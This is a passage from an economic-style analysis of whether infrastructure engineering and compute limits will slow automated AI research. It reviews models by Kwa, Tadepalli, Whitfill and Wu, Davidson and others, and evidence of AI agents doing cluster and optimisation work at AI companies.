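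If infrastructure is the last work left to automate, how fast its share shrinks matters most. With a middle value for v, cutting the human-only share from 15% to 1% takes about 3,500 times as much effective compute. The model starts with software efficiency growing fivefold a year and compute growing 2.6-fold. At those rates, the cut takes a little over three years, though acceleration along the way would shorten it. The Full Takeoff Model implied about six months for the last 10% of tasks. Nobody has measured how difficult the last tasks are, so both figures depend on the assumed shape of a curve.

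Automating part of the work late still lowers the speedup only a little in this model, because Kwa assigns labour just 12–35% of the combined returns to labour and compute. With middle values, the exponent on labour is about 0.21. If only humans can do 15% of the work, AI can then speed up research by a factor of at most 1.5. Reducing that share to 1% raises the limit to 2.6. Most of the growth in research output comes from compute and better software, which continue to improve while people do the remaining work.

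In L/(1 − f), doubling the staff also has the same effect as halving the human-only share. Kwa assumes that research staff double every year until 2029. A company that left all its infrastructure work to people could offset part of the lag by hiring, if it could find the engineers.

The comparison with infrastructure fails when something other than skill keeps AI from doing the work. In Kwa's second equation, more effective compute always moves some work from people to AI. If access rules or a lack of robots kept AI from the remaining tasks, f would stop rising at some level, perhaps 90%, until the company changed its rules or bought the robots, and it could then jump. One change in access rights might give AI most on-call work in a week, which a smooth curve can't represent.

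### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa's second analysis, from July 2026, works backwards from the eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic reported between 2021–2024 and the second quarter of 2026, to estimate how much more research its contributors got done. Kwa starts from the uplift formula with coding as the work that gets faster and everything else as the human-only share, and assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI. The growth in code output, M, is then

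M = g^σ · U^(1−σ)

because M depends both on how fast people code and on how much of their time they still spend coding. For M = 8, Kwa calculates:

| σ | Speedup of coding (g) | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

Uplift hardly changes from row to row. If σ is low, people must have become extremely fast at coding but now spend little time on it, having moved the saved hours to other research, whereas if σ is high, they are less sped up but code for most of the day. These differences in speed and time nearly cancel for an eightfold increase in code output, but would cancel less well for a much larger one. By Greenblatt's rule, an uplift of 2.83 gives an R&D speedup of 1.77, close to the factor of 1.7 that the AI Futures Project derived from METR's *Independent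 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The calculation depends on a line of code being worth as much as before. The Decoder reported that Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In an earlier METR experiment, developers who could use AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for their tasks. Dividing by Kwa's rough central estimate of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. But output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times by the second quarter. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa doubts that it became so much wordier in half a year. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, thinks the real increase may be closer to 2.5-fold, which would make uplift about 1.6 and the R&D speedup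 1.3.

Kwa then allows for code that AI speeds up less. This version separates low-stakes code from high-stakes code, where mistakes cost more and people check more carefully. Kwa assumes that the two kinds substitute poorly for each other (σ = 0.5) and that the speedup of high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup of low-stakes code. Kwa's results for an eightfold increase are:

| High-stakes share of coding time before AI | Speedup of low-stakes code | Speedup of high-stakes code | Researcher uplift |
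|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 |
| 30% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 |
| 70% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 |

Kwa combines the two kinds of code inconsistently. The calculation assumes that people divide their coding time optimally after AI arrives, but the starting division is optimal under the same weights only when the shares are equal. If people also divided their time optimally before AI, as the late-share formula assumes, uplift would be 2.8 in the first row and 2.4 in the last. With this correction, uplift still exceeds 2, as Kwa concludes, but it falls rather than rises as the high-stakes share grows.

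Infrastructure fits this version fairly well. Kwa gives large experiments as one reason to believe that high-stakes work took up at least 10% of coding time. Kwa adds in a footnote that a different speedup for research infrastructure engineers could be modelled the same way, though in that example infrastructure engineers are sped up more than researchers, which is the reverse of late automation.

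The eightfold increase in merged code doesn't show how large the slow share is. Shares from 10% to 70% all fit that increase and give nearly the same uplift. Merged code also doesn't measure physical repairs or time on call, and it barely reflects the work of an engineer who prevents a failed run by deleting one bad line. A company could report eight or even twenty times as much code while its launch and repair work went no faster than in 2024.

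Kwa's basic calculation leaves half of all research work, including everything that isn't coding, at its old speed. If AI later made that half eight times as fast too, except for infrastructure work equal to 15% of all research work, uplift at σ = 1 would rise from 2.8 to 5.9. It would reach 8 if infrastructure sped up as well. Most of the gain from this next stage of automation would therefore arrive even if infrastructure came last, though the share would be smaller at lower values of σ.

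### A human-only share that shrinks as AI improves

In an October 2026 paper, Tadepalli examines when AI progress can keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of chips. In the model, AI improves in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, which is how much work it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute. As the level of technology, A, rises, the share of tasks that only humans can do falls as A^(−μ) and efficiency rises as A^η.

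However much AI labour there is, research output cannot exceed

L · (human-only share)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers. This is the same ceiling as the one on uplift in the first section. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, the value in GATE, because "no estimate of σ exists" for AI and human research work. At that value, a human-only share of 15% would let research output grow up to 130-fold. Under fixed proportions, the same share would cap it at 6.7-fold.

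For progress to keep accelerating, capability and efficiency both have to improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The conditions are

λμ > (1 − σ)β for capability, and λη > β for efficiency

where λ reflects duplicated effort between researchers and β the growing difficulty. If only efficiency improves, AI becomes ever more productive at its own tasks while people hold up the rest. If only capability improves, the same AI labour has to cover more and more tasks, with less of it for each.

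Automating infrastructure late could cause the capability condition to fail. If people kept doing infrastructure work permanently, the human-only share would stop shrinking, and acceleration would eventually have to end, however small the share was. But with a permanent share of 1%, research output could grow 100-fold before reaching the ceiling if σ = 0, and more than 130,000-fold if σ = 0.61. In the second case, the permanent share would make no practical difference for a long time.

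A human-only share that shrinks slowly may also be enough. Tadepalli estimates how fast AI is taking over research tasks by combining METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks in METR's test suite. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. At that pace, a human-only share of 15% would fall to 1% in about 13 months, or in a little over two years if compute stopped growing and only software improved. To satisfy the capability condition, the share has to shrink by about 29% a year through software progress alone, or by about 58% under fixed proportions.

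Infrastructure could therefore lag well behind the average task and its share could still shrink fast enough. In Tadepalli's simulations, which vary all the inputs, both conditions for sustained acceleration hold in 49% of cases. Only efficiency falls short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. A slow-shrinking infrastructure share would raise both 7% figures, but in this model the more likely obstacle is that AI doesn't get cheaper to run quickly enough.

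The estimate of how fast the share shrinks is fragile because it depends on how many hours of research work lie in very long tasks. Tadepalli fits that from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours. Under other plausible fits, the share takes anywhere from nine months to almost three years to fall from 15% to 1%. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clear scope, unlike a hung run on thousands of GPUs.

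A more basic problem for infrastructure is that Tadepalli's estimate ranks tasks by how long they take a person, which doesn't account for access rules or the need for somebody on site. It assumes that an AI with an eight-hour time horizon can do every task shorter than eight hours and no longer ones. Swapping a failed GPU takes a technician minutes, so by this ranking AI should have taken it over years ago. A stress test that runs for eight hours counts as hard, although an AI agent needs little skill to start it and read the result.

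Tadepalli's model counts only the chips that run AI researchers as compute. It leaves out the chips that run experiments, which Tadepalli names as one of the largest possible bottlenecks. The model can therefore show what happens when infrastructure engineers are a scarce kind of researcher, but not what happens when their work determines how many large experiments other researchers can run.

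## Can AI research progress without large experiments?

Infrastructure engineering slows research only to the extent that research needs large experiments. In the earlier invented example, a programme of six large experiments took 49 weeks once AI did the design, coding and analysis, and people spent 12 of those weeks on bring-up. If one-week runs on a few machines could replace four of the six experiments, the programme would take about 21 weeks, including 4 weeks of bring-up. If small runs could replace all six, slow bring-up would hardly affect research, though the company would still need large runs to train the models it sells.

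There is little direct evidence on how many large experiments small ones could replace. Most of the debate is about the broader question of whether more and better research labour can make up for a shortage of chips.

### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution, between labour and experiment compute at AI companies. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023. They assume that each company chose the mix of staff and compute that gave it the most research for its money. Computation has become far cheaper relative to wages, so σ depends on how strongly companies shifted towards it:

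ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly a company's ratio of experiment compute to employees responds to a change in wages relative to the price of compute. If the average wage rises tenfold relative to that price, a company with σ = 1 uses ten times as much compute per employee, and a company with σ = 0 doesn't change its mix. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, which implies an almost 400-fold increase. If that estimate is right, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and enough extra labour could make research go arbitrarily fast on the same chips.

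Their second version of the calculation allows for the growth of the largest models. It replaces experiment compute with the number of frontier-scale experiments a company could run:

E = x · K/T

T is the compute the company spends on training its models. The factor x is how far researchers can shrink an experiment and still learn the same from it. If a run at one-thousandth of full size is just as informative, x is 1,000. With this change, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more frontier-scale experiments.

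The two versions reach opposite answers from the same fact, that wages have become a smaller share of what companies spend on research. The first uses the price of a unit of computation, which fell. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computation as it got cheaper, which suggests that it can substitute for researchers' labor. The second uses the price of a frontier-scale experiment, which rose because the largest models grew faster than computation got cheaper. Companies spent a growing share on these experiments even as they got more expensive, which suggests that the experiments have no substitute.

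Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with other samples and methods:

| Sample or method | σ, using compute | σ, using frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All the data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for two-way causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

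They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is true of the right-hand column. But 0.89 is below 1, so with different compute prices even the simpler version could imply a limit to what labour can do. The right-hand column is also less precise than it looks, because the main estimate is compatible with values up to about 0.7 given the uncertainty in the data.

The data have serious weaknesses, most of which Whitfill and Wu point out. They had no figures for experiment compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes in advance the number of frontier-scale experiments, one of the two inputs whose relationship they want to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different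 estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. An error that stayed the same over the decade would not change σ, but if the true ratio drifted, both estimates of σ could be wrong.

Many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites, and the mix of chips at each company is partly guesswork. Headcount includes sales and office staff. The dataset has only 27 observations from four companies, and the calculation treats all employees as equally skilled and fast. Whitfill and Wu don't settle on either version of the equation. The simpler one uses better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute should not have changed σ, and it changed σ enormously. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they both co-wrote, calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

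### Davidson's case that chips run short only late

Any σ below 1 limits how fast research can go with a fixed stock of chips, but the limit can be high. Davidson, writing for Forethought, calculates it for several values of σ, giving labour and compute equal weight. The table also includes speeds below that limit, calculated with the same formula.

| Growth in labour | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
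|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2.4× | 2.8× | 3.2× |
| 1,000× | 4.9× | 10× | 32× |
| 100,000× | 5.5× | 20× | 316× |
| unlimited | 5.7× | 32× | no ceiling |

The value of σ in the first column is close to an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI has used that estimate to argue that a shortage of compute would soon stop the acceleration. Davidson thinks σ for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. Within that range, the choice of σ makes little difference when labour has grown tenfold but a large one when it has grown 100,000-fold, so Davidson expects compute to become a serious limit only late in the acceleration. How late is a matter of judgement, because the two columns already differ by a factor of three when labour has grown a thousandfold.

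Some of Davidson's reasons are about the economic estimates, which come from workplaces where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two. Forecasting automated research means extrapolating them over several orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure what happens when a factory gets more workers, not smarter or faster ones. They tend to be higher over longer periods, because firms reorganise to use whatever they have most of. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise in days or weeks. If people still ran the infrastructure, though, any change that required a different cluster set-up would take as long as it does now.

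Other reasons concern AI research itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips. Researchers might also learn to predict the behaviour of large models from ever smaller ones. And some research needs few expensive runs, such as work on scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and check its own work. Davidson points out that only one of these approaches has to keep working for progress to continue. Davidson discussed with AI researchers what unlimited labour could do, and finds a ceiling below 10 implausible.

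The argument that research can progress because experiments will need less compute fails if the experiments have to keep pace with the largest models. Better algorithms reduce the compute a small test needs, but they also let a company train a more capable model on its full cluster, and the number of tests it can run near that scale stays the same. The company could avoid this by no longer making its largest model more ambitious, but it would then give up some of the benefit of its chips in return for faster research at a fixed scale.

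Davidson replies to the frontier-scale argument with evidence from the past decade. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer experiments near that size, yet algorithms didn't improve more slowly. A commenter on the essay answered that a single company need not run fewer experiments as its largest run grows. If that run grows from $1 million to $100 million, the company can still run 500 experiments at a thousandth of the size for another $50 million. Davidson thought that companies had expanded their largest runs faster than their total compute, but wasn't confident.

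Ryan Greenblatt, also in the comments, argued against the low values of σ. Since AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by only three or four. He argued that if the two were poor substitutes, labour should by now be so scarce relative to compute that more chips would add almost nothing to progress. Davidson found this convincing against a model that uses compute as the input, but much less so against one that uses the number of frontier-scale experiments, because that number has not grown by orders of magnitude. Their disagreement therefore depends on which input the model uses, the same assumption that separates Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

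Davidson puts the chance that software alone raises effective compute 100,000-fold within a year at 10–40%, allowing for compute bottlenecks.

### Improvements that appear only at scale

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute mixed. Its many co-authors include Davidson and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They take Whitfill and Wu's result to mean that software alone could not keep accelerating progress if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. It is unclear whether experiments do need this. Small runs may reveal little about what works at larger sizes, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small ones.

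The best measurements of how much size matters come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier estimate found that language models needed about 22,000 times less computation in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. To explain this gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from small models, retrained them and measured the loss. At that scale, all the improvements they tested combined reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten.

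Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes with two designs, the transformer, which today's language models use, and the LSTM, which it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the computation that a typical notable model used in 2023 gives a factor of about 350. The transformer and one other change whose benefit also grows with scale account for 88% of the gains that the researchers could reconstruct, measured in logarithms.

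This supports the case for large experiments, because a company that compared the two designs only once, at a small size, would have badly underestimated the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some improvements make small models worse and large ones better. A company that tested every idea on small runs first would discard these improvements.

But the study also supports Davidson. None of its models had more than 29 million parameters, while the largest Apertus model has 70 billion. By training models at several small sizes and comparing the trends, the researchers found that the transformer's advantage was growing. They already knew which design had won, and their figure for 2023 depends heavily on the slope of the LSTM's trend. Still, an AI researcher could apply the same method to hundreds of new designs without a large cluster.

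The other change shows the risk of relying on such trends. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. They derived it from runs that were too small and made other errors, such as not counting some of the models' parameters. The rule did little harm within the range they had tested. At larger sizes, it led developers to build models that were too big for their data, until Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction improved training efficiency by a factor of 3.7 for a typical notable model of 2023, if developers had been following the old rule.

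Small runs may not be able to test every kind of improvement, even if they can test many. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished AI model cheaper to run, and less where it takes many, as in designing new architectures. In one of their mathematical models, the total cost of computation is the sum of two parts, and AI improves only one. If the parts start out equal, the total can fall by at most half, by Amdahl's law. They call this pattern a growth spurt because progress is fast until the part AI doesn't improve makes up nearly all of the cost.

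Scale-dependence also affects forecasts that don't mention experiments. In Davidson's models, r measures the returns to research. Chan and colleagues report estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI, which would allow progress to accelerate. These estimates come from years when compute grew quickly. If some of the gains attributed to research appeared only because models got bigger, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

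### What researchers told Forethought

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that every colleague had been replaced by 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports overall estimates that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. The interviewers also asked how much faster experimental work would go if AI ran experiments at smaller scales wherever possible.

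| Researcher | Implied pace of AI progress | Gain from smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3 times | more than from removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) |
| 3 | 20 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 15–20% |

The person who expected the most from small experiments also expected the fastest progress, and the person who expected the least from them expected the slowest. Researcher 5 doesn't fit this pattern, and five people are too few to establish one. But even among people who do this work, expectations for small experiments range from a 5% gain to a tenfold speedup.

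Most of the researchers thought waiting for experiments to run would be the main constraint. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. They expected AI labour to help small experiments more than large ones, because most of the work in a small experiment is writing the code. Teams also usually find the bugs in small runs before they start a large one. A few percent saved on a large run could still be worth more than many small experiments.

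One researcher gave examples of techniques that small experiments would have missed, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. RLHF works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, because a model that can barely follow a question has little to learn from the ratings. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by looking for the smallest scale at which a technique starts to work, but they first have to suspect that such a scale exists.

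The interviewers found their subjects through their own professional networks, and warn that the group probably represents people who expect fast progress. The answers also predate the coding agents of 2025 and 2026. The estimates of 2 to 20 assume that maintaining and expanding physical infrastructure is automated at once, but Forethought acknowledges that it might not be.

### The slow corporations

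In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland approach the question by imagining less labour instead of more. They compare three companies with the same total compute, 10 million H100-years (the work 10 million H100 chips do in a year).

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
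| Their quality | today's median | a normal mixture | all world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose 200,000 AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match all of SlowCorp's progress. If losing that much labour slows research tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up by at least a similar factor, and Greenblatt's best guess is a 20-fold speedup. Anyone who expects AutomatedCorp to be only slightly faster than NormalCorp has to explain why extra labour would stop helping just at today's level.

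One possible explanation is that companies already balance labour against compute. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to a wheat farm, which would produce far less with a hundredth of the water but hardly more with a hundred times as much. They doubt that this effect matters much, because the field has kept progressing while compute grew by more than seven orders of magnitude. As in the exchange over σ, their answer is weaker if the relevant input is the number of frontier-scale experiments.

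Davidson considered a similar case, a company of slow aliens with our chips, and called it probably the strongest argument against the frontier-scale view. The view implies that the aliens would have no use for more compute, because they couldn't write code fast enough to use what they had. Davidson thinks more compute would still help them, for example by letting them search automatically through many designs, but a defender of the view could deny this.

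SlowCorp also has a handicap that AutomatedCorp does not. To use its compute in a week, it would need about 650,000 chips per employee, and nobody has developed research methods for such a ratio. A company that had always had few people and many chips would have automated its experiments long ago and would do much better than SlowCorp. The tenfold slowdown may therefore be partly due to the sudden change, which would make it weaker evidence about the gain from extra labour.

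Other differences are smaller. Employees get in each other's way more as their number grows, so Greenblatt and Lifland gave SlowCorp a fifth of NormalCorp's staff but gave AutomatedCorp 50 times NormalCorp's staff. People also need time to get started, which hurts a one-week project more than a one-year one. The best researchers may also matter more than typical ones.

In the thought experiment, Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore how long runs take, including any advantage AutomatedCorp would get from having 50 years for its experiments and any trouble SlowCorp would have fitting a long run into a week. They also assume that by then algorithms are so efficient that a model about as good as GPT-4 takes 100 chips and a week to train. A company with 10 million chips could then test ideas on 100,000 such models at once, without running any large experiments. It is unclear whether the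 results would carry over to its best models, and the interviewees disagreed about this too.

### Too few chips, or too few people who can use them

A company may be unable to run the large experiments it wants because it has too few chips, or too few people who can get thousands of chips to work together. Almost all the arguments in this section are about the number of chips.

| Argument | Limit it concerns | How it treats infrastructure engineers |
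|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu | chips | as part of total headcount |
| Davidson on compute bottlenecks | chips | as labour that AI already supplies |
| Improvements that appear only at scale | both, since large runs need both | not separately |
| Forethought's interviews | chips and running time | as automated, with a caveat about physical work |
| Slow corporations | chips | as automated |

The debate over Amdahl's law and Tadepalli's model are both about human labor, and the model leaves out experiment compute. Chan and colleagues list compute and hard-to-automate tasks as separate obstacles, and say that no data exist on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

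Scarce chips and scarce infrastructure engineers are different limits on AI research. Even if Davidson is right that labour can largely make up for scarce chips, AI analysts may not be able to make up for scarce infrastructure engineers. If Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate is right, frontier-scale experiments would stay scarce even after infrastructure engineering was automated, although better utilisation and fewer failures would allow a limited number of extra runs.

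Shortages of chips and of infrastructure engineers can look alike from outside a company, because both make researchers wait for results, but the company can distinguish them by how its GPUs are being used. When chips are scarce, finished code waits in a queue while every GPU is busy with useful work. When infrastructure engineers are scarce, code also waits, but some of the GPUs are idle, hung or running at low utilisation. Buying more chips shortens the queue if chips are scarce, but if engineers are scarce it gives the same engineers more machines to look after.

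Small experiments ease the shortages of both chips and infrastructure engineers, since they need fewer chips and much less work to get the hardware running. If automated researchers come to rely on them, people could keep running the large clusters for years without slowing research much. If the important discoveries still require large runs, a company needs enough chips and enough engineers, because a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

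Companies could find out which input they are short of. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data are too weak to settle such questions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, much more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. They also ask companies to publish staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers, so that economists can treat the two as different inputs. Asking managers the same question about twice the infrastructure engineers, with everything else unchanged, would measure the infrastructure bottleneck, which none of the estimates of σ can isolate.

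## What does AI use inside the leading companies show about the order of automation?

The calculations so far assume that AI takes over infrastructure engineering after the rest of research. Eight AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI in 2024 expected something closer to the opposite. They thought engineering work such as coding and debugging would drive automation over the next few years, and that planning research would be harder to automate. They made this forecast before anyone had agents that could work alone for hours. Companies now use such agents every day, and some evidence of what the agents do is public.

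In its November 2026 primer, AISI describes agents at AI companies that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects the agents also propose and test their own ideas, but people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. By this account, AI already does some infrastructure work, but "fixing research infrastructure" could mean anything from repairing a test script to rescuing a run on 10,000 chips.

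### A fault that crashed tens of thousands of jobs

Anthropic gives a more specific example, in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's AI model, a little text about the incident and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally take two to three days. Assuming eight-hour days, Claude was 8 to 12 times as fast.

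This work is clearly infrastructure engineering, and Claude did it on a live cluster. Anthropic had evidently decided to allow an agent that access, at least with an engineer in charge, so the access rules that could delay automation elsewhere didn't prevent it here.

The fault was easy for an AI agent to test, though. Tens of thousands of jobs can't each have been using thousands of chips, so most must have been small. Claude could change a setting, rerun a small job and soon see whether it crashed. The engineers who trained Apertus faced faults that appeared only at full scale, where testing each explanation ties up the whole machine. An agent that reasons ten times as fast saves much less time on such faults.

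Anthropic also chose the example, which comes from the most open-ended category of tasks in the company's data on Claude Code. Claude succeeded at 76% of these tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the results and counted a session as a success only if the agent clearly finished the task without needing corrections.

A 76% success rate would reduce on-call work but not eliminate it. Suppose AI resolves 76% of incidents ten times as fast as people do, and people resolve the other 24% at their old speed. If all incidents used to take equally long, the total time falls by a factor of 3.2. The incidents AI can't resolve probably take longer than average, which would make the gain smaller. People would also still have to be on call for them at night and at weekends, when Lablup's cluster had its longest delays.

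Agents also do maintenance that people would have put off. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. That greatly overstates the time saved, since nobody would have spent four years on it, but the systems still became more reliable. Similar preventive work on a training cluster would leave fewer failures to respond to.

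Faster coding can also make infrastructure engineering more difficult. Anthropic gives the example of GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software. GitHub received about a billion code changes in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, and it has been struggling to add enough capacity. A research cluster could have the same problem if agents submit experiments much faster than the designers of its storage and scheduling software expected.

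### Work with a clear score

Agents have made their largest gains at making code run faster, which is part of the software side of infrastructure engineering. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026.

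Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Production code leaves much less room; ByteDance's, for example, runs at 55% utilisation. The comparison with people is more informative than the 52-fold speedup, because the AI and the people started from the same code.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment with similar work. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Nobody worked without AI, so this speedup is in addition to any that Opus 4.6 provided.

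In their 2025 paper *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues applied AI to the algorithms that run large computer systems. Language models repeatedly rewrote an algorithm, and an automatic test selected the best versions. Some of the results beat the best human designs, with programs up to five times as fast or costs up to 50% lower. One of the tasks came from running mixture-of-experts models on many GPUs. An infrastructure team would otherwise do this work by hand, and AI was already good at it before the 2026 models.

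Such tasks suit AI because a computer can score each attempt. Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, makes this argument about the software for training and running models in general in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). Training speed is easy to measure in tokens per second per GPU, and a finished model's efficiency in cost per answer. Engineers have also already broken these problems into smaller, well-known ones. Lambert expects agents to bring the efficiency of running models close to the limits of the chips within a few years.

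Reliability is harder to score. An agent can find out in minutes whether a change makes a training step faster. But it may have to wait weeks to find out whether a change prevents a failure that happens once a week on 10,000 chips, unless it can simulate the failure or cause it deliberately. Meta's engineers did both, so some reliability work can be turned into the kind of task that AI learns quickly. Somebody still has to build the simulator, though, and it will only contain failures that somebody has thought of.

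### Whether ideas or infrastructure will be scarcer

Lambert fully agrees with industry researchers who expect models to be superhuman "distributed GPU engineers" in a few years. Lambert thinks this will make experimenting with models far easier but won't make the models themselves dramatically different. The best AI researchers today are known for their ability to implement their ideas and scale them up in complex infrastructure. As agents take over that work, Lambert expects good ideas to become much more valuable relative to good execution.

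This is almost the reverse of the premise that infrastructure is automated last. But Lambert also thinks it is reasonable to expect AI to automate research on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) in two to three years, at least the work on architecture and data for current kinds of models. So in Lambert's view, AI gets very good at infrastructure and at this part of research at about the same time, and more original ideas stay scarce for longer.

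"A few years" is also late by the standards of the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters expect AI that can do all AI research in 2027. Combining their date for research with Lambert's date for infrastructure would produce a lag of a year or more that neither source predicts, because Lambert's forecast is slower.

The evidence on whether AI can produce good research ideas is mixed. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, agents achieved at most 15% of the gain that a human innovation had produced. Anthropic reports a much better result from an April 2026 project in which agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments,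 but people chose the problem and decided how to score the results.

The agents' method succeeded on small models but did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. This matters for infrastructure because testing whether the method was useful still required large models. If AI produces many more results like this, researchers will want more large experiments to check them.

Anthropic thinks most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, rather than from rare insights, and it considers Claude excellent at this work. If that describes research accurately, the distinction between having ideas and running infrastructure is less sharp than Lambert makes it, because researchers work out what to try next partly by finding out what broke.

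### Mixed categories

Most published figures can't show whether infrastructure lags, because they combine it with other work. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026, but that figure covers everything Anthropic classes as engineering, including both infrastructure and ordinary coding. Coding makes up so much of the total that the figure would be about the same even if people still launched and watched every large run by hand.

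Anthropic also draws the line between engineering and research in different places. It uses the crashed training jobs as an example of engineering, but includes "figuring out why a training run kept crashing" among the investigations it uses to test research judgement. For the test, it found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, gave different models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, given the outcome of each session, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

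The person had chosen badly in these cases. In 127 others, where the person's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. An engineer with a hung run would therefore gain from asking Claude for a second opinion, but might lose time by always following it. The results also don't separate investigations of crashed runs from others, such as why a model scored badly on a benchmark.

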